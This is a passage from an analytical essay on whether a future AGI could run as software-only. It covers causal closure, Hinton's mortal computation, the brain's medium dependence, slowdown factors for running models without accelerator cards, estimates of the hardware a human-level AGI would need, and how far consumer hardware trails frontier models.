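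### When a higher level follows its own rules

Bennett's objection would be much stronger if the physical details of a machine kept affecting the results of its programs. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) offer a way to check this in *Software in the natural world*. They call a higher level of description "causally closed" if setting the quantities at that level gives as much control over what happens next at that level as setting the lower-level details would. They treat any system with such a level as running something like software. For example, when a computer runs c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b, not on the spin of the electrons in the computer's transistors.

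One of their examples is the Ehrenfest model of a gas. In a small version, four molecules, A, B, C and D, are in a box with two connected chambers. At each step, one molecule, chosen at random, moves to the other chamber with probability 1/2. A full description lists which chamber each molecule is in, so there are 16 possible arrangements. A higher-level description gives only z, the number of molecules in the left chamber.

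Suppose z is 1. The molecule on the left has a 1/4 chance of being picked, and a picked molecule moves half the time, so z falls to 0 with probability 1/8. The other three have a combined 3/4 chance of being picked, so z rises to 2 with probability 3/8. Otherwise, z stays at 1. These probabilities are the same whether the molecule on the left is A, B, C or D. Someone who knows only z can therefore predict the next z as well as someone who knows where every molecule is, so z is causally closed.

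If A were sticky and moved only a quarter of the time when picked at random, knowing z would no longer be enough. The probability that z falls to 0 would be 1/16 if A were alone on the left, but still 1/8 if B were alone there. Adding A's position to the higher-level description would make it closed again. If every molecule moved at its own rate, the description would have to list them all and would no longer be higher-level.

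A digital chip is designed to behave like the gas without the sticky molecule. Its circuits treat one range of voltages as 0 and another as 1, so small differences between transistors don't change the bits. Some bits can still come out wrong, for example if the chip overheats. Even in normal use, an AI model's output can depend slightly on the chip, because chips of different designs may add the same numbers in a different order. This changes how the results are rounded, and occasionally the model picks a different token.

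Rosas and colleagues prove that causal closure is equivalent to a condition on prediction:

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

Here X is the full physical description, Z is the higher-level one, and I is mutual information, the number of bits of information that one quantity provides about another. If the two sides are equal, the physical details add nothing to a prediction of Z. Researchers can in principle check this with recorded data, but the result guarantees control over Z only if they have observed the whole system.

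Closure is too broad to define software. A gas in a box meets the condition, and so does pure random noise, though Rosas and colleagues class the noise as a trivial computation. They admit that closure might be only a necessary condition for software and treat it as sufficient to see what follows. Closure does work well as a test of whether hardware details affect a result. It also counters the claim that the line between software and hardware is arbitrary, because whether a computer's current bits are enough to predict its next bits doesn't depend on whether people choose to describe it in bits or in voltages.

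### Mortal computation

Some machines would fail this test, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has proposed building them. Hinton (2023) explains in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* that digital computers need a lot of energy and precise manufacture so that exactly the same model can run on different pieces of hardware. He calls such a model "immortal" because it survives the loss of any one machine. A computer that learns could instead use very low-power analogue circuits, which calculate with continuous physical quantities such as currents, and adapt to the quirks of its own parts. Hinton calls this computation "mortal" because the knowledge is lost when the hardware fails.

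Suppose an analogue part should multiply its input by 2. In one device, manufacturing flaws make the part 10% too weak, so training raises its setting to about 2.22. In another, the part is 10% too strong, so training lowers the setting to about 1.82. Both devices now multiply by 2. But if someone copies the setting of 2.22 to the second device, it multiplies by about 2.44, which is 22% too much. A network with billions of such parts in many layers could produce nonsense if its settings were copied this way.

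*A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) describes the same trade-off. Hardware becomes much more efficient only if its own physics does the calculation, instead of digital circuits that emulate it. Learning can compensate for differences between devices, but each network then fits only the device it learned on. Many learning methods that suit this hardware may not compete with the standard method on digital chips.

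*Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) uses the instruction set as the boundary between software and hardware. Computations defined by an instruction set are immortal because a whole class of machines can perform them. The paper defines a mortal computation as any computation that is not immortal, since nobody yet has an independent definition. Under this definition a computation is either mortal or not, but the example of the two devices suggests that mortality comes in degrees. If an engineer measured that one part was 10% weak and the other 10% strong, she could convert 2.22 into 1.82 and copy the knowledge after all. With billions of parts that affect one another and change with age, the measurement might be impractical, or it might be a hard engineering problem that a specialised team could solve in a few years.

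A mortal computer's knowledge can also be transferred without anyone reading its settings. Hinton notes that a younger analogue computer can take it over. This could work by training the new machine to imitate the old one's answers. The new machine would have different settings and would probably lack some of the old one's abilities.

An AGI of this kind would fail the program reading. The frontier models that companies sell today pass it because they are digital.

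### Brains and neuromorphic machines

The human brain is the best-known case where software and hardware seem inseparable. Laydevant, Wright and colleagues (2023) argue in *The hardware is the software* that the physics of brains and bodies shapes thinking, so they are not hardware that runs software. They imagine "Lasans", intelligent aliens whose ancestors evolved to produce and detect laser light. In human brains, communication takes about 35 times as much energy as computation. Light carries signals over long distances much more efficiently, so the Lasans' brains would have less need to save energy on communication and would probably work quite differently from ours.

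The four physicists, who work on AI hardware, find the same influence in the history of AI. The chess computer Deep Blue used an algorithm that suited its special-purpose chips, and neural networks advanced quickly once researchers ran them on GPUs. Hooker named this pattern in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), where she also wrote that it is impossible to think of human intelligence without picturing the brain it runs on.

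Hardware can shape what people invent without being necessary for the finished product. GPUs influenced which kinds of neural network researchers pursued, but a CPU can do the same multiplications with the finished weights, only more slowly. Laydevant and colleagues, who also do not think intelligence depends completely on its hardware, ask neuroscientists to look for "physics-agnostic" principles of intelligence, which would work on any hardware. If such principles exist, at least part of what a brain does can be separated from the brain.

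The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta (2026) discusses neuromorphic computers, whose design borrows from the nervous system, in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*. She calls a system "practically medium independent" if it meets two conditions. First, someone must be able to implement a formal description of the system in a fundamentally different material, using resources that people could realistically obtain. Second, the description must account for everything the system is known to be able to do.

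Both conditions are necessary because each is easy to meet alone. A simple neural network runs well on silicon but leaves out most of what brain tissue does. A simulation of every molecule in a brain might leave out nothing, but no computer could run it. The philosopher Zoe Drayson objects that computation is by definition the implementation of a formal system, so it is as medium independent in neurons as in electronics. Chirimuuta replies that this point achieves little if running the computation without neurons would take a data centre the size of Asia.

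She argues that the brain probably fails her test because a portable design would have used too much energy. Suppose a person signals with one arm. If only "up" and "down" count, each position carries one bit. If an observer can tell 16 angles apart, each position carries four bits without a second arm, but the code is harder to transfer to something without a joint, such as a candle. Nervous tissue needs a lot of energy, and an animal that ignored most of the tissue's physical properties would waste it. The brain runs on about 17 watts, whereas a large computing cluster can draw 2 megawatts, more than 100,000 times as much.

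This is a good argument that the brain uses its chemistry, but a less convincing one that a machine without that chemistry would lose much ability. Chirimuuta acknowledges that neuroscientists disagree about how much molecular detail they can leave out, and cites a very simplified model of part of the visual cortex that did surprisingly well.

Her conclusion that "human-like AGI" is not feasible on digital hardware applies only to systems that have the full set of human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, because they approximate the brain's own algorithms. She leaves open whether artificial neural networks have, or will have, an "alien" kind of intelligence. An alien system could still meet definitions of AGI such as Morris and colleagues', which require only that a system perform well enough on cognitive tasks.

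In a footnote, Chirimuuta suggests that today's deep learning models are arguably medium dependent too, because they are feasible only on specialised hardware. This stretches her own definition. GPUs and CPUs are both silicon chips, so a model that needs a GPU depends on the chip's design and speed, not on a fundamentally different material. This dependence is real but differs in kind from the brain's, since the same weights still give the same answers on a slower chip.

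Shiller calls a system "enbrained" to the degree that particular pieces of hardware always do particular parts of its computation and do nothing else. Human brains are fairly enbrained because, for example, the visual cortex keeps processing vision year after year. A GPU is not, because the same circuits handle one layer of a model and then the next, or one user's question and then another's. Neuromorphic chips such as Intel's Loihi are closer to brains in this respect because their processors have their own local memory and so tend to keep the same roles.

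But an enbrained system can be easy to copy. Shiller's own example is a Bitcoin-mining chip with a separate circuit for each part of a standard calculation called SHA-256, which any laptop can do with a short program. The Taalas chip, with one model's weights etched into it, is another example. You therefore can't tell from how specialised a machine is whether other hardware could have the same abilities.

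### Testing how separable a system is

An engineer can test whether an ability is separable from the device it runs on by copying everything she can read out of that device into another and giving both the same exam. If both score 90%, the ability was separable from the original device. If the copy scores only 40%, she can retrain it and record how much training it takes to reach 90%. A copy that needs 1% of the original training has kept most of what the first device learned, while one that needs all of it has kept almost nothing.

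How well a mortal network transfers depends on the target device, so the engineer has to specify that device. The network might transfer fairly well to a device from the same production batch, badly to one from another factory, and not at all to a digital chip.

| System | What it takes to move its abilities to another device |
|---|---|
| Digital model, same kind of chip | Copy the file |
| Digital model, different kind of chip | Copy the weights and adapt the program |
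| Analogue network whose flaws engineers can measure | Copy the settings and correct them for each device |
| Analogue network whose flaws nobody can measure | Train the new device to imitate the old one |
| Human brain | No known way to copy it, though teaching passes on part of what it knows |

The engineer should record the time taken separately from the score, as Burnell and colleagues recommend for tests of AGI. Otherwise, a copy that gets every answer right but misses the deadline would look the same as one that has lost its knowledge. If the PC with the added card had enough memory, it would pass the copying test even without the card, and only the time it would take to answer is uncertain.

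## How much slower an AGI would run without special hardware

A PC could run Ergo, Amazon's model with 1.1 trillion weights, even though only a small part of the model would fit in the PC's memory. The program would read a batch of weights from the disk, do the arithmetic, and overwrite that batch with the next one. A fast disk delivers about 7 gigabytes a second. If each token required reading all 1.1 terabytes of weights, a token would take more than two and a half minutes, and a 500-word answer would take more than a day.

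An AGI that is a digital model can run on any general-purpose computer with enough storage, though perhaps too slowly for anyone to wait for the result. The useful questions are therefore how long the computer takes, how much memory it needs and how much energy it uses.

The slowdown factor measures the time:

slowdown factor = time on ordinary hardware ÷ time on the hardware that suits the system best

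To measure the slowdown, both machines have to do the same task with the same weights. If a PC with an accelerator card finishes a job in one hour and the same PC without the card takes 20 hours, the slowdown is a factor of 20. That number means little unless one names the task and both machines, since "ordinary hardware" could be a cheap laptop or a rack of data-centre GPUs.

The factor also depends on how the program is written. Steve Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) gives the example of using a PC to run games made for Nintendo's SNES, a 1990 console with a clock speed of about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted to reproduce the console's behaviour exactly struggled to run the games at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, which has a thousand times the clock speed. Less exact programs had run the same games in the 1990s on 25-megahertz PCs, with only about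 eight times the console's clock speed. Most of the extra computation in the exact version went into copying details of the old hardware that made little difference to the game.

### One model, with and without the card

The weights of a 40-billion-weight model fill 20 gigabytes if each is stored in 4 bits, or half a byte. The research organisation Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that this is about the largest model that fits on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top PC gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory.

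If the model uses all its weights for every token, the processor has to read 20 gigabytes from memory each time. That sets a limit on its speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ data read per token

Bandwidth is how much data memory can deliver each second. A typical recent desktop has two memory channels, each delivering 8 bytes up to 5.6 billion times a second, for a total of about 90 gigabytes a second. The RTX 5090 has 512 data lines, each carrying 28 billion bits a second, for a total of about 1,800 gigabytes a second. The desktop can therefore produce at most 4.5 tokens a second and the card at most 90, a slowdown factor of 20.

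At 4.5 tokens a second, the desktop generates about 200 words a minute, a little slower than most adults read, so someone who only wanted to chat might not buy the card. But many models now generate long chains of reasoning before they answer, and Epoch AI notes that their outputs can average 20,000 tokens. The card could generate that much in under four minutes, while the desktop alone would need about 75.

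The slowdown is different for processing the question, because arithmetic limits the speed instead of memory. Each token takes about 80 billion operations, two for each weight. If, in round figures, the card does 100 trillion operations a second and the desktop's CPU does 1 trillion, the CPU takes about 100 times as long.

| Task | With the card | Without it | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a 2,000-token question | 1.6 seconds | 160 seconds | 100 |
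| Write a 450-token answer | 5 seconds | 100 seconds | 20 |
| Both | 6.6 seconds | 260 seconds | About 40 |

The slowdown also grows when one machine runs many conversations at once. The processor can fetch each weight once and use it in all of them, so speed depends less on memory bandwidth and more on arithmetic. At the arithmetic limit, the card could generate 1,250 tokens a second in total and the CPU 12.5. Without the card, a single copy of an AGI would run 20 times slower, and a team of copies could run up to 100 times slower.

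These speeds are too high for both machines, because real programs never get the full bandwidth and have to read more than the weights. For every token, a model also reads the KV cache, which stores data about the conversation so far. Epoch AI allows about 7 gigabytes for the cache in a conversation of 8,000 tokens, which would cut the speed of both machines by about a quarter and leave the slowdown factor at 20.

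In a longer conversation of 20,000 tokens, the cache would take about 16 gigabytes, and the model and cache would no longer fit on the card together. The owner would have to compress the cache, choose a smaller model, or keep some of the data in the PC's slower memory and lose much of the card's speed advantage. The slowdown factor can therefore change abruptly when a system outgrows the card's memory.

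Better software can make the card unnecessary without changing the slowdown factor. If the model used only a tenth of its weights for each token, the processor would read 2 gigabytes per token instead of 20. The desktop could then write up to 45 tokens a second and the card up to 900. The factor would still be 20, but the desktop could generate 20,000 tokens of reasoning in less than eight minutes, which is fast enough for many jobs. Whether an AGI needs the card therefore depends on the speed people require as well as the ratio between the two machines.

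### How large the factor could get

An AGI might use a different kind of algorithm and depend much more on its hardware. Byrnes proposed this dependence as a variable in Kokotajlo and Nabeshima's January 2021 poll, *Which variables are most important for predicting and influencing how AI goes?* (Alignment Forum copy). His scale ran from a 10% gain to a trillionfold one, and a factor of 20 to 100 is much closer to the low end.

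Another reader replied that the variable was interesting but too predictable. The reader would have been surprised if custom hardware made an AGI more than 100 times faster than the hardware other major AI companies use, and was willing to bet on less than 10 times. But the reader thought custom hardware would obviously be 1,000 times faster than a consumer laptop's CPU.

The two predictions are compatible because they compare the custom chip with different machines. An AGI might run five times faster on its developer's own chip than on a rival's GPUs, and 1,000 times faster than on a laptop. The factor of five matters for forecasting whether rival companies could run the AGI, and the factor of 1,000 for forecasting whether it could spread to home computers.

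Byrnes answered that he didn't really know and had done very little research. He thought unusual hardware could plausibly change energy use by many orders of magnitude but would probably affect speed less. He gave less than a 5% chance to an overwhelming speedup from quantum computing. A hundredfold gain from replacing GPUs with a custom chip would have surprised him less than a further hundredfold gain from replacing that chip with one that computes with light or imitates neurons. GPUs do far fewer things at once than the brain, and a custom chip might already close much of that gap.

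In the best-known early measurement, Google reported in 2017 that its first TPU ran neural networks about 15 to 30 times faster than the CPUs and GPUs of the same period, and did 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt. Google was testing its own chip on its own programs, and the GPU in the comparison was not built mainly for AI. That same year, Nvidia began adding circuits to its data-centre GPUs for multiplying large blocks of numbers, the same operation the TPU was built to do. The advantage of a special chip can therefore shrink within a few years if makers of common chips adopt the same idea.

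Amazon's newer figures are consistent with the bet. The company reports that adding the Trainium3SR chip made Ergo up to about 5.5 times as fast as on Trainium3 alone.

The bet was about an AGI whose algorithm nobody knew, so none of this settles it. The gains from more exotic chips are probably small for today's models because GPUs influenced which kinds of model researchers pursued. If AI systems or researchers found a very different algorithm that worked much better, it might suit GPUs poorly, and its slowdown factor could be far higher than any companies report now.

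Comparing chips by the number of operations they can do per second would also give the wrong factor, because it leaves out memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* tracks this number along with a newer index that includes both. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while its capacity for low-precision arithmetic had grown only 2.6 times.

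Energy use has to be compared separately from speed. Byrnes points out that a chip could use 1,000 times as much power as the brain, or about 20 kilowatts, and still be cheap to run. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $2 an hour, less than the minimum wage where he lives. But a million copies would draw about 20 gigawatts, roughly the output of 20 large nuclear reactors. Inefficient hardware would therefore limit the number of copies long before it stopped anyone from running one. Chirimuuta considers it an open question how closely hardware would have to resemble the brain to match its efficiency, robustness and adaptability.

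### How much hardware a human-level AGI needs

The slowdown factor compares two machines, but judging whether either is fast enough requires an estimate of how much computing an AGI needs. Byrnes made an unusually low estimate in January 2023. He gave a 75% chance that a single gaming PC with an RTX 4090, then Nvidia's top gaming card, would be enough for human-level AGI at human speed, and an 85% chance that a high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run one at no less than a fifth of human speed.

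He used "human-level" to mean as good at science as John von Neumann, one of the twentieth century's leading mathematicians. His estimate applies about three years after the method becomes widely known, when people have had time to make it efficient, rather than to the first AGI anyone builds.

Byrnes treats the brain as an upper limit on the computation an AGI needs, since the brain already does what the AGI has to do. He starts from a report by Joe Carlsmith, who estimated that the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses (connections between neurons) and that each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals a second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 operations per signal, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. Byrnes argues for fewer synapses and only one operation per signal, which gives no more than 10^14 operations a second. An RTX 4090 can do about 8.3 ×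 10^13 operations a second.

Byrnes thinks the true requirement is lower still, perhaps by a factor of 100, because programmers would not have to simulate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying them, which takes far longer. If researchers understood how the brain learns, they could program the method directly. This is plausible, but Byrnes admits he gives no justification for the factor of 100.

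Chess offers some support. A neural network with fewer than 50 million weights can play better than any person, while a honey bee has about a billion synapses. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom Byrnes quotes, thinks that science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but that nobody knows how much better.

The memory estimate is less certain. Byrnes guessed that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes. He reasoned that about a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, holds the kind of knowledge that a language model also has, such as vocabulary and facts about insects. He estimated this knowledge at 10^10 bits by comparison with GPT-3, then multiplied by ten for the whole cortex. An RTX 4090 reads about 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could read everything the AGI knows 100 times a second. It might not need to read all of it each time, because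 most human memories seem to be inactive at any moment. For example, people often fail to notice that a painting resembles an old drawing until somebody mentions the drawing.

In June 2024 Byrnes corrected the estimate twice. A reader had reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The text alone might take 3 gigabytes or more, so Byrnes raised his limit for the whole brain to about 100 gigabytes. He also decided that he had confused the information a brain stores with the capacity it needs. A learner may have to keep track of a huge number of guesses about the world, most of them wrong, in case evidence for one builds up. It can discard most of those guesses only once it has finished learning.

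Byrnes left his percentages unchanged because he had already allowed for errors of this size, but the first correction matters more than that suggests. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so an AGI with 100 gigabytes of knowledge wouldn't fit on it. Most of the knowledge would have to stay in the PC's main memory, and reading it once at 90 gigabytes a second would take about a second. The PC might still be enough if the AGI needed only a small part of its knowledge at a time, but his claim about one gaming PC would then depend on that.

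### The objections about memory

Jacob Cannell, who has also written about the computing that AGI needs, made a more basic objection to a draft. As Byrnes understood it, compressing knowledge into less memory increases the calculation needed to use it. A compressed file on a PC, for example, takes up less space, but the PC has to unpack it before anyone can read it. A brain with 100 trillion synapses and only 100 gigabytes of knowledge may be using the extra synapses to avoid that work.

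A commenter on the post estimated the memory bandwidth an AGI would need. If it needs 10^14 synaptic signals a second and the processor must fetch about one byte for each, the memory has to deliver 10^14 bytes a second. One RTX 4090 delivers 10^12, so the AGI would need 100 of them, even if a single card could do the arithmetic. The commenter added that a GPU reaches its advertised speed only when it multiplies large, full blocks of numbers. The brain's connections are sparse, so most entries in such a block would be zeros, and the GPU would waste most of its work on them.

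Byrnes replied that if the brain's extra synapses saved calculation, the brain should get more thinking out of each operation than GPT-3 does. By his rough count, GPT-3 needs about 3 × 10^11 operations to process a token and learn from it. The language-related tenth of the cortex does about 3 × 10^12 operations in 0.3 seconds, which he takes to be the time of one thought. On these figures, GPT-3 is ten times as efficient as the brain. The commenter used other assumptions and found the two about equal. Both comparisons assume that one step of GPT-3 is equivalent to one human thought, and neither Byrnes nor the commenter had a way to test that.

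Another commenter thought Byrnes had assumed his conclusion by using GPT-3 to measure how much knowledge human-level language requires. The commenter considered the hardest part of the question to be whether a model of that size could ever reach human level.

A further comment estimated the hardware needed to copy the brain neuron by neuron. With 68 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron and one byte per connection, the weights would take up 68 terabytes. If every connection worked 1,000 times a second, 17 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips could do the arithmetic, but about 850 would be needed to hold the weights. Byrnes considers this approach a mistake, like simulating a calculator's transistors to do arithmetic.

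| Estimate | What it assumes | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher | Human ingenuity has a hundred or a thousand years to improve the program | Possibly a home computer from 1995 |
| Byrnes | Researchers program the brain's method directly | One RTX 4090 |
| Commenter on memory traffic | Each synaptic signal requires a byte from memory | 100 RTX 4090s |
| Commenter on copying neurons | Every connection needs its own stored weight | About 850 H100s |
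| Metaculus forecasters in early 2023 | 3 × 10^17 operations a second, five years after the first AGI | About 3,600 RTX 4090s, counting only arithmetic |

The people in the table disagree mainly about how much of the brain's machinery, or of today's inefficient software, an AGI would have to keep. The programmers of the SNES emulators faced a similar choice. Byrnes suspects that the Metaculus forecasters expected little improvement in algorithms, though he notes that their AGI had to meet a much lower standard than matching von Neumann. At the other extreme, *Is it possible to prevent AGI?* (2026) suggests that one might have to limit computers to the level of 1985 to be sure that none could run an AGI, though no existing program comes close to confirming that computers near that level could run one.

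A 75% chance that one gaming PC would be enough looks too high. It depends on researchers finding an efficient method within a few years of the first AGI, and Byrnes says that if he is badly wrong, the most likely reason is that they don't. They might fail to discover some principle that the brain uses and make up for it with far more hardware. But even if the objections are right, an AGI would need only hundreds or thousands of chips. At the highest estimate in the table, it would use less than 1% of the Colossus 2 data centre. So an AGI could be too demanding for any home PC and still run at full speed on existing hardware.

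These figures are for running an AGI, and training is harder to estimate from the brain. Byrnes calculates that raising a baby to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computing as a year of the engineer's work. For AI, the same ratio is several hundred million, according to an extrapolation that he attributes to Holden Karnofsky. Byrnes has no good explanation for the difference. Even the lower ratio would mean about 20 years of training on a PC that could run an AGI at human speed, unless several PCs could share the work.

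### How far home computers trail the frontier

There is better evidence on what home computers can do with existing models. In *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (2025), Epoch AI compared the best models that fit on a single gaming card with the best models of any kind. It limited model size to 28 billion weights for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090, both at 4 bits per weight. It then fitted separate trend lines to the scores of the small models and the frontier models, and measured the gap between the lines in months.

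| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro, questions from many academic subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond, difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, ratings by people who compare two answers | 12.4 months |

For example, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 30 billion weights scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2025, compared with 52 for OpenAI's o1, a frontier model from December 2024. This version of Qwen3 uses only about 3 billion of its weights for each token, so by the bandwidth rule even a desktop without an accelerator card could run it at up to about 60 tokens a second.

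The lag is probably longer in real use. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, and the lag was longest on LM Arena, where people judge the answers to their own questions. But the gap there was closing, because small models' ratings were rising by 125 points a year and frontier models' by 80.

Epoch AI published these results in August 2025, and its *Open-weight models* page lists no newer comparison for gaming cards. The page does have newer figures for open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) of any size. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's capability index. In cybersecurity, the lag was six to seven months in October 2026. Models that fit on a gaming card can't be better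 than the best open-weight models overall, so home users are presumably at least that far behind.

The models that can run on laptops with more memory have also improved quickly. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article, tracks the best open-weight model that could run on a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory. The best model's score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, although the laptop's maximum memory stayed the same. Index scores are not proportional to intelligence, so the article's claim of a 4.7-fold increase in intelligence is not meaningful. Apple also sold faster chips during those two years, but a faster chip only makes the same model answer sooner, so most of the gain must have come from better models and better ways of compressing them.

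If AGI followed the same pattern, a gaming PC could match the first AGI's test scores about a year after that AGI appeared in a data centre. The lag might be longer for an AGI that had to reason for hours or remember months of work, because its cache could fill the graphics card's memory. The lag also depends on whether companies release their models' weights. If nobody released a model close to the frontier, owners of gaming PCs could fall further behind even though their hardware was fast enough.

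## Whether an added accelerator module still counts as software-only

For the PC with the added card, only the installed-hardware reading is in doubt, and the answer depends on how many people already own a suitable card. But "accelerator" covers everything from a gaming card to a chip that can run only one model, and some accelerators tie a system to its hardware much more tightly than others. Four questions help to tell them apart:

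1. Does the system still work without the module, only slower?
2. Would another maker's module do?
3. Can someone send the system's abilities to another machine as a file?
4. Is the module already common in computers in use?

The system meets the program condition if its abilities fit in a file and it still works without the module. It meets the installed-hardware reading if the module is already common or the system is fast enough without it. None of the four readings depends on whether another maker's module would work, but a rare module could become common sooner if one would, since several companies can usually make more modules than one can. The fixed-compute reading also depends on whether the developers needed extra modules to achieve the advance. Adding an accelerator doesn't affect the bodiless reading, because it doesn't give the system a body or make it need one.

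### Seven kinds of module

A gaming GPU has its own fast memory, and the PC copies a model's weights into it. Without the card, the same model runs on the PC's CPU at perhaps a twentieth to a hundredth of the speed. AMD and Intel sell cards that could replace an Nvidia card once someone adapts the program.

A laptop's NPU usually shares main memory with the CPU instead of having its own. According to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm build NPUs into processors, while Hailo sells them separately for the Raspberry Pi 5, a computer about the size of a bank card.

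An FPGA card has a grid of small logic circuits, and a configuration file determines how they connect. An FPGA from another maker needs its own version of that file, which engineers can usually generate from the same design with some changes. Few home computers contain an FPGA.

Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network in which the same few kinds of calculation repeat in every layer. A transformer-only chip has the order of those calculations built into its circuits but still loads the weights from a file. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the startup Etched's Sohu chip as an example. Such a chip could run a new transformer as soon as its developers released the weights, but it might not be able to run an AGI of another design.

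The Taalas HC1 is a demonstration chip with built-in weights for Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights that Meta released in 2024. AnySilicon reports that the factory writes the weights into read-only memory, while a smaller rewritable memory holds the KV cache and some additional weights.

Rager and Webster, who write about the safety of brain-inspired hardware, describe networks of tiny wires that could develop into the kind of analogue computer Hinton calls mortal. Researchers make such a network by placing a drop of liquid full of nanowires onto a surface, where the wires form a different layout each time. Electrical signals then strengthen or weaken the connections.

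A quantum co-processor calculates with qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1. For a few kinds of problem, such as finding the prime factors of a large number, known quantum methods take far fewer steps than any known method for ordinary computers. A PC can simulate a quantum chip, but with the most direct method, each extra qubit doubles the memory needed.

### The verdicts

The table covers a hypothetical AGI that appears at the end of 2026 and is too slow to be useful without the module. The fixed-compute column adds the assumptions that the developers needed such modules to build the AGI and could use only those that already existed.

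| Module | Bodiless | Program | Installed-hardware | Fixed-compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming GPU | Yes | Yes | Yes for PCs whose card has enough memory | Yes |
| NPU in a laptop | Yes | Yes | Yes for some jobs on recent laptops | Yes |
| FPGA card | Yes | Yes | No for home PCs | Yes, if existing cards are enough |
| Transformer-only chip | Yes | Yes | No for home PCs | Only if the developers already had enough of them |
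| Chip with one model's weights built in | Yes | Yes for the model, no for the chip | No | Yes for the model's abilities, no for the extra speed |
| Analogue device that nobody can read out | Yes | No | No | No |
| Quantum co-processor | Yes | In principle only | No | No |

Under the installed-hardware reading, the answer for a gaming GPU is "yes" only if the card has enough memory to hold the model. The 20-gigabyte model from the earlier example would not fit on an 8-gigabyte card. If an AGI were that size, a forecaster who counted every PC with a gaming card would greatly overestimate how many people could run it. A better estimate would count only PCs whose cards have at least 20 gigabytes, plus room for the conversation.

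An NPU would speed up reading the question but not writing the answer. Current NPUs do 10 to 90 trillion operations a second, according to heise online. At full speed, one could read the 2,000-token question from the same example in 2 to 16 seconds, compared with 160 for the CPU. Writing speed is limited by memory speed, and the NPU shares its memory with the CPU, so on a laptop with memory as fast as the desktop's, either would write at most 4.5 tokens a second. An NPU would therefore be good enough for answering a yes-or-no question about a long contract, but slow for writing a new contract.

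Under the program reading, a system with an added transformer-only chip or FPGA still counts as software-only because the chip's limits don't apply to the model. For example, a model that suits a transformer-only chip also runs on a GPU. With an FPGA, even the accelerator's design arrives as a file, but a PC owner still needs an FPGA to use it.

### When the model is built into the chip

The reason to fix a model's weights in a chip is that making them changeable takes much more hardware. *Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic* (2026) compares two versions of a design for superconducting circuits, which carry current without resistance: one that can run only a single model, and one that can load any model with the same structure. The flexible version needs 6.8 to 11 times as much logic circuitry, not counting the memory for its weights. The ratio could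 be different for ordinary silicon, but *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparable one for chips that calculate inside their memory, where a rewritable memory cell can take up more than ten times the area of a read-only one.

Liu and colleagues' design shows how the weights can become part of the wiring. They worked it out for GPT-oss 120B, an OpenAI model with about 120 billion weights that anyone can download. Each of its artificial neurons multiplies 2,880 inputs by 2,880 weights and adds up the results. Since each weight takes up only 4 bits, it can have just 16 different values, so many inputs share the same weight. The chip can add those inputs first and multiply once:

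a·x₁ + a·x₂ + … + a·xₙ = a(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)

Here a is the shared weight and the x's are the inputs. The neuron needs 16 multiplications, one for each possible weight value, instead of 2,880. A wire carries each input to the place on the chip that handles the value of its weight, so the only record of the weight is where the wire ends.

To change the model, a factory would have to make new chips with different wiring. Liu and colleagues put the weights in the upper layers of wiring to limit how much would have to change. Of the 70 photomasks, the stencils that print a chip's layers, 60 could stay the same across all 16 chips in the design. They estimate that the first set would cost $184 million to develop and switching to new weights another $44.3 million. They based these figures on a computer layout and have not built the chips.

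Taalas has built a chip, the HC1, with Llama 3.1 8B in its silicon. The company's website, *The Model is The Computer*, contrasts models in this form with today's AI models, which "are software". This is a fair description of how the HC1 works, because the chip doesn't load Llama's weights from a file as a GPU does. But the same model can still run as software on other hardware. A compressed version runs on a Raspberry Pi 5, though very slowly, as heise online points out.

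The table therefore gives separate program verdicts for the model and the chip. If the HC1 held an AGI, the AGI would be software-only in the program sense because the same abilities would exist in a file that other computers could run. The HC1 itself would be a machine that could run only that AGI. When people ask whether an AGI is software-only, they are usually asking about its abilities, so the "yes" for the model is more useful.

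Taalas compressed the weights to 3 or 6 bits each, so the chip's version differs slightly from the one Meta released and gives somewhat worse answers. But the compressed weights would also fit in a file of 3 to 6 gigabytes.

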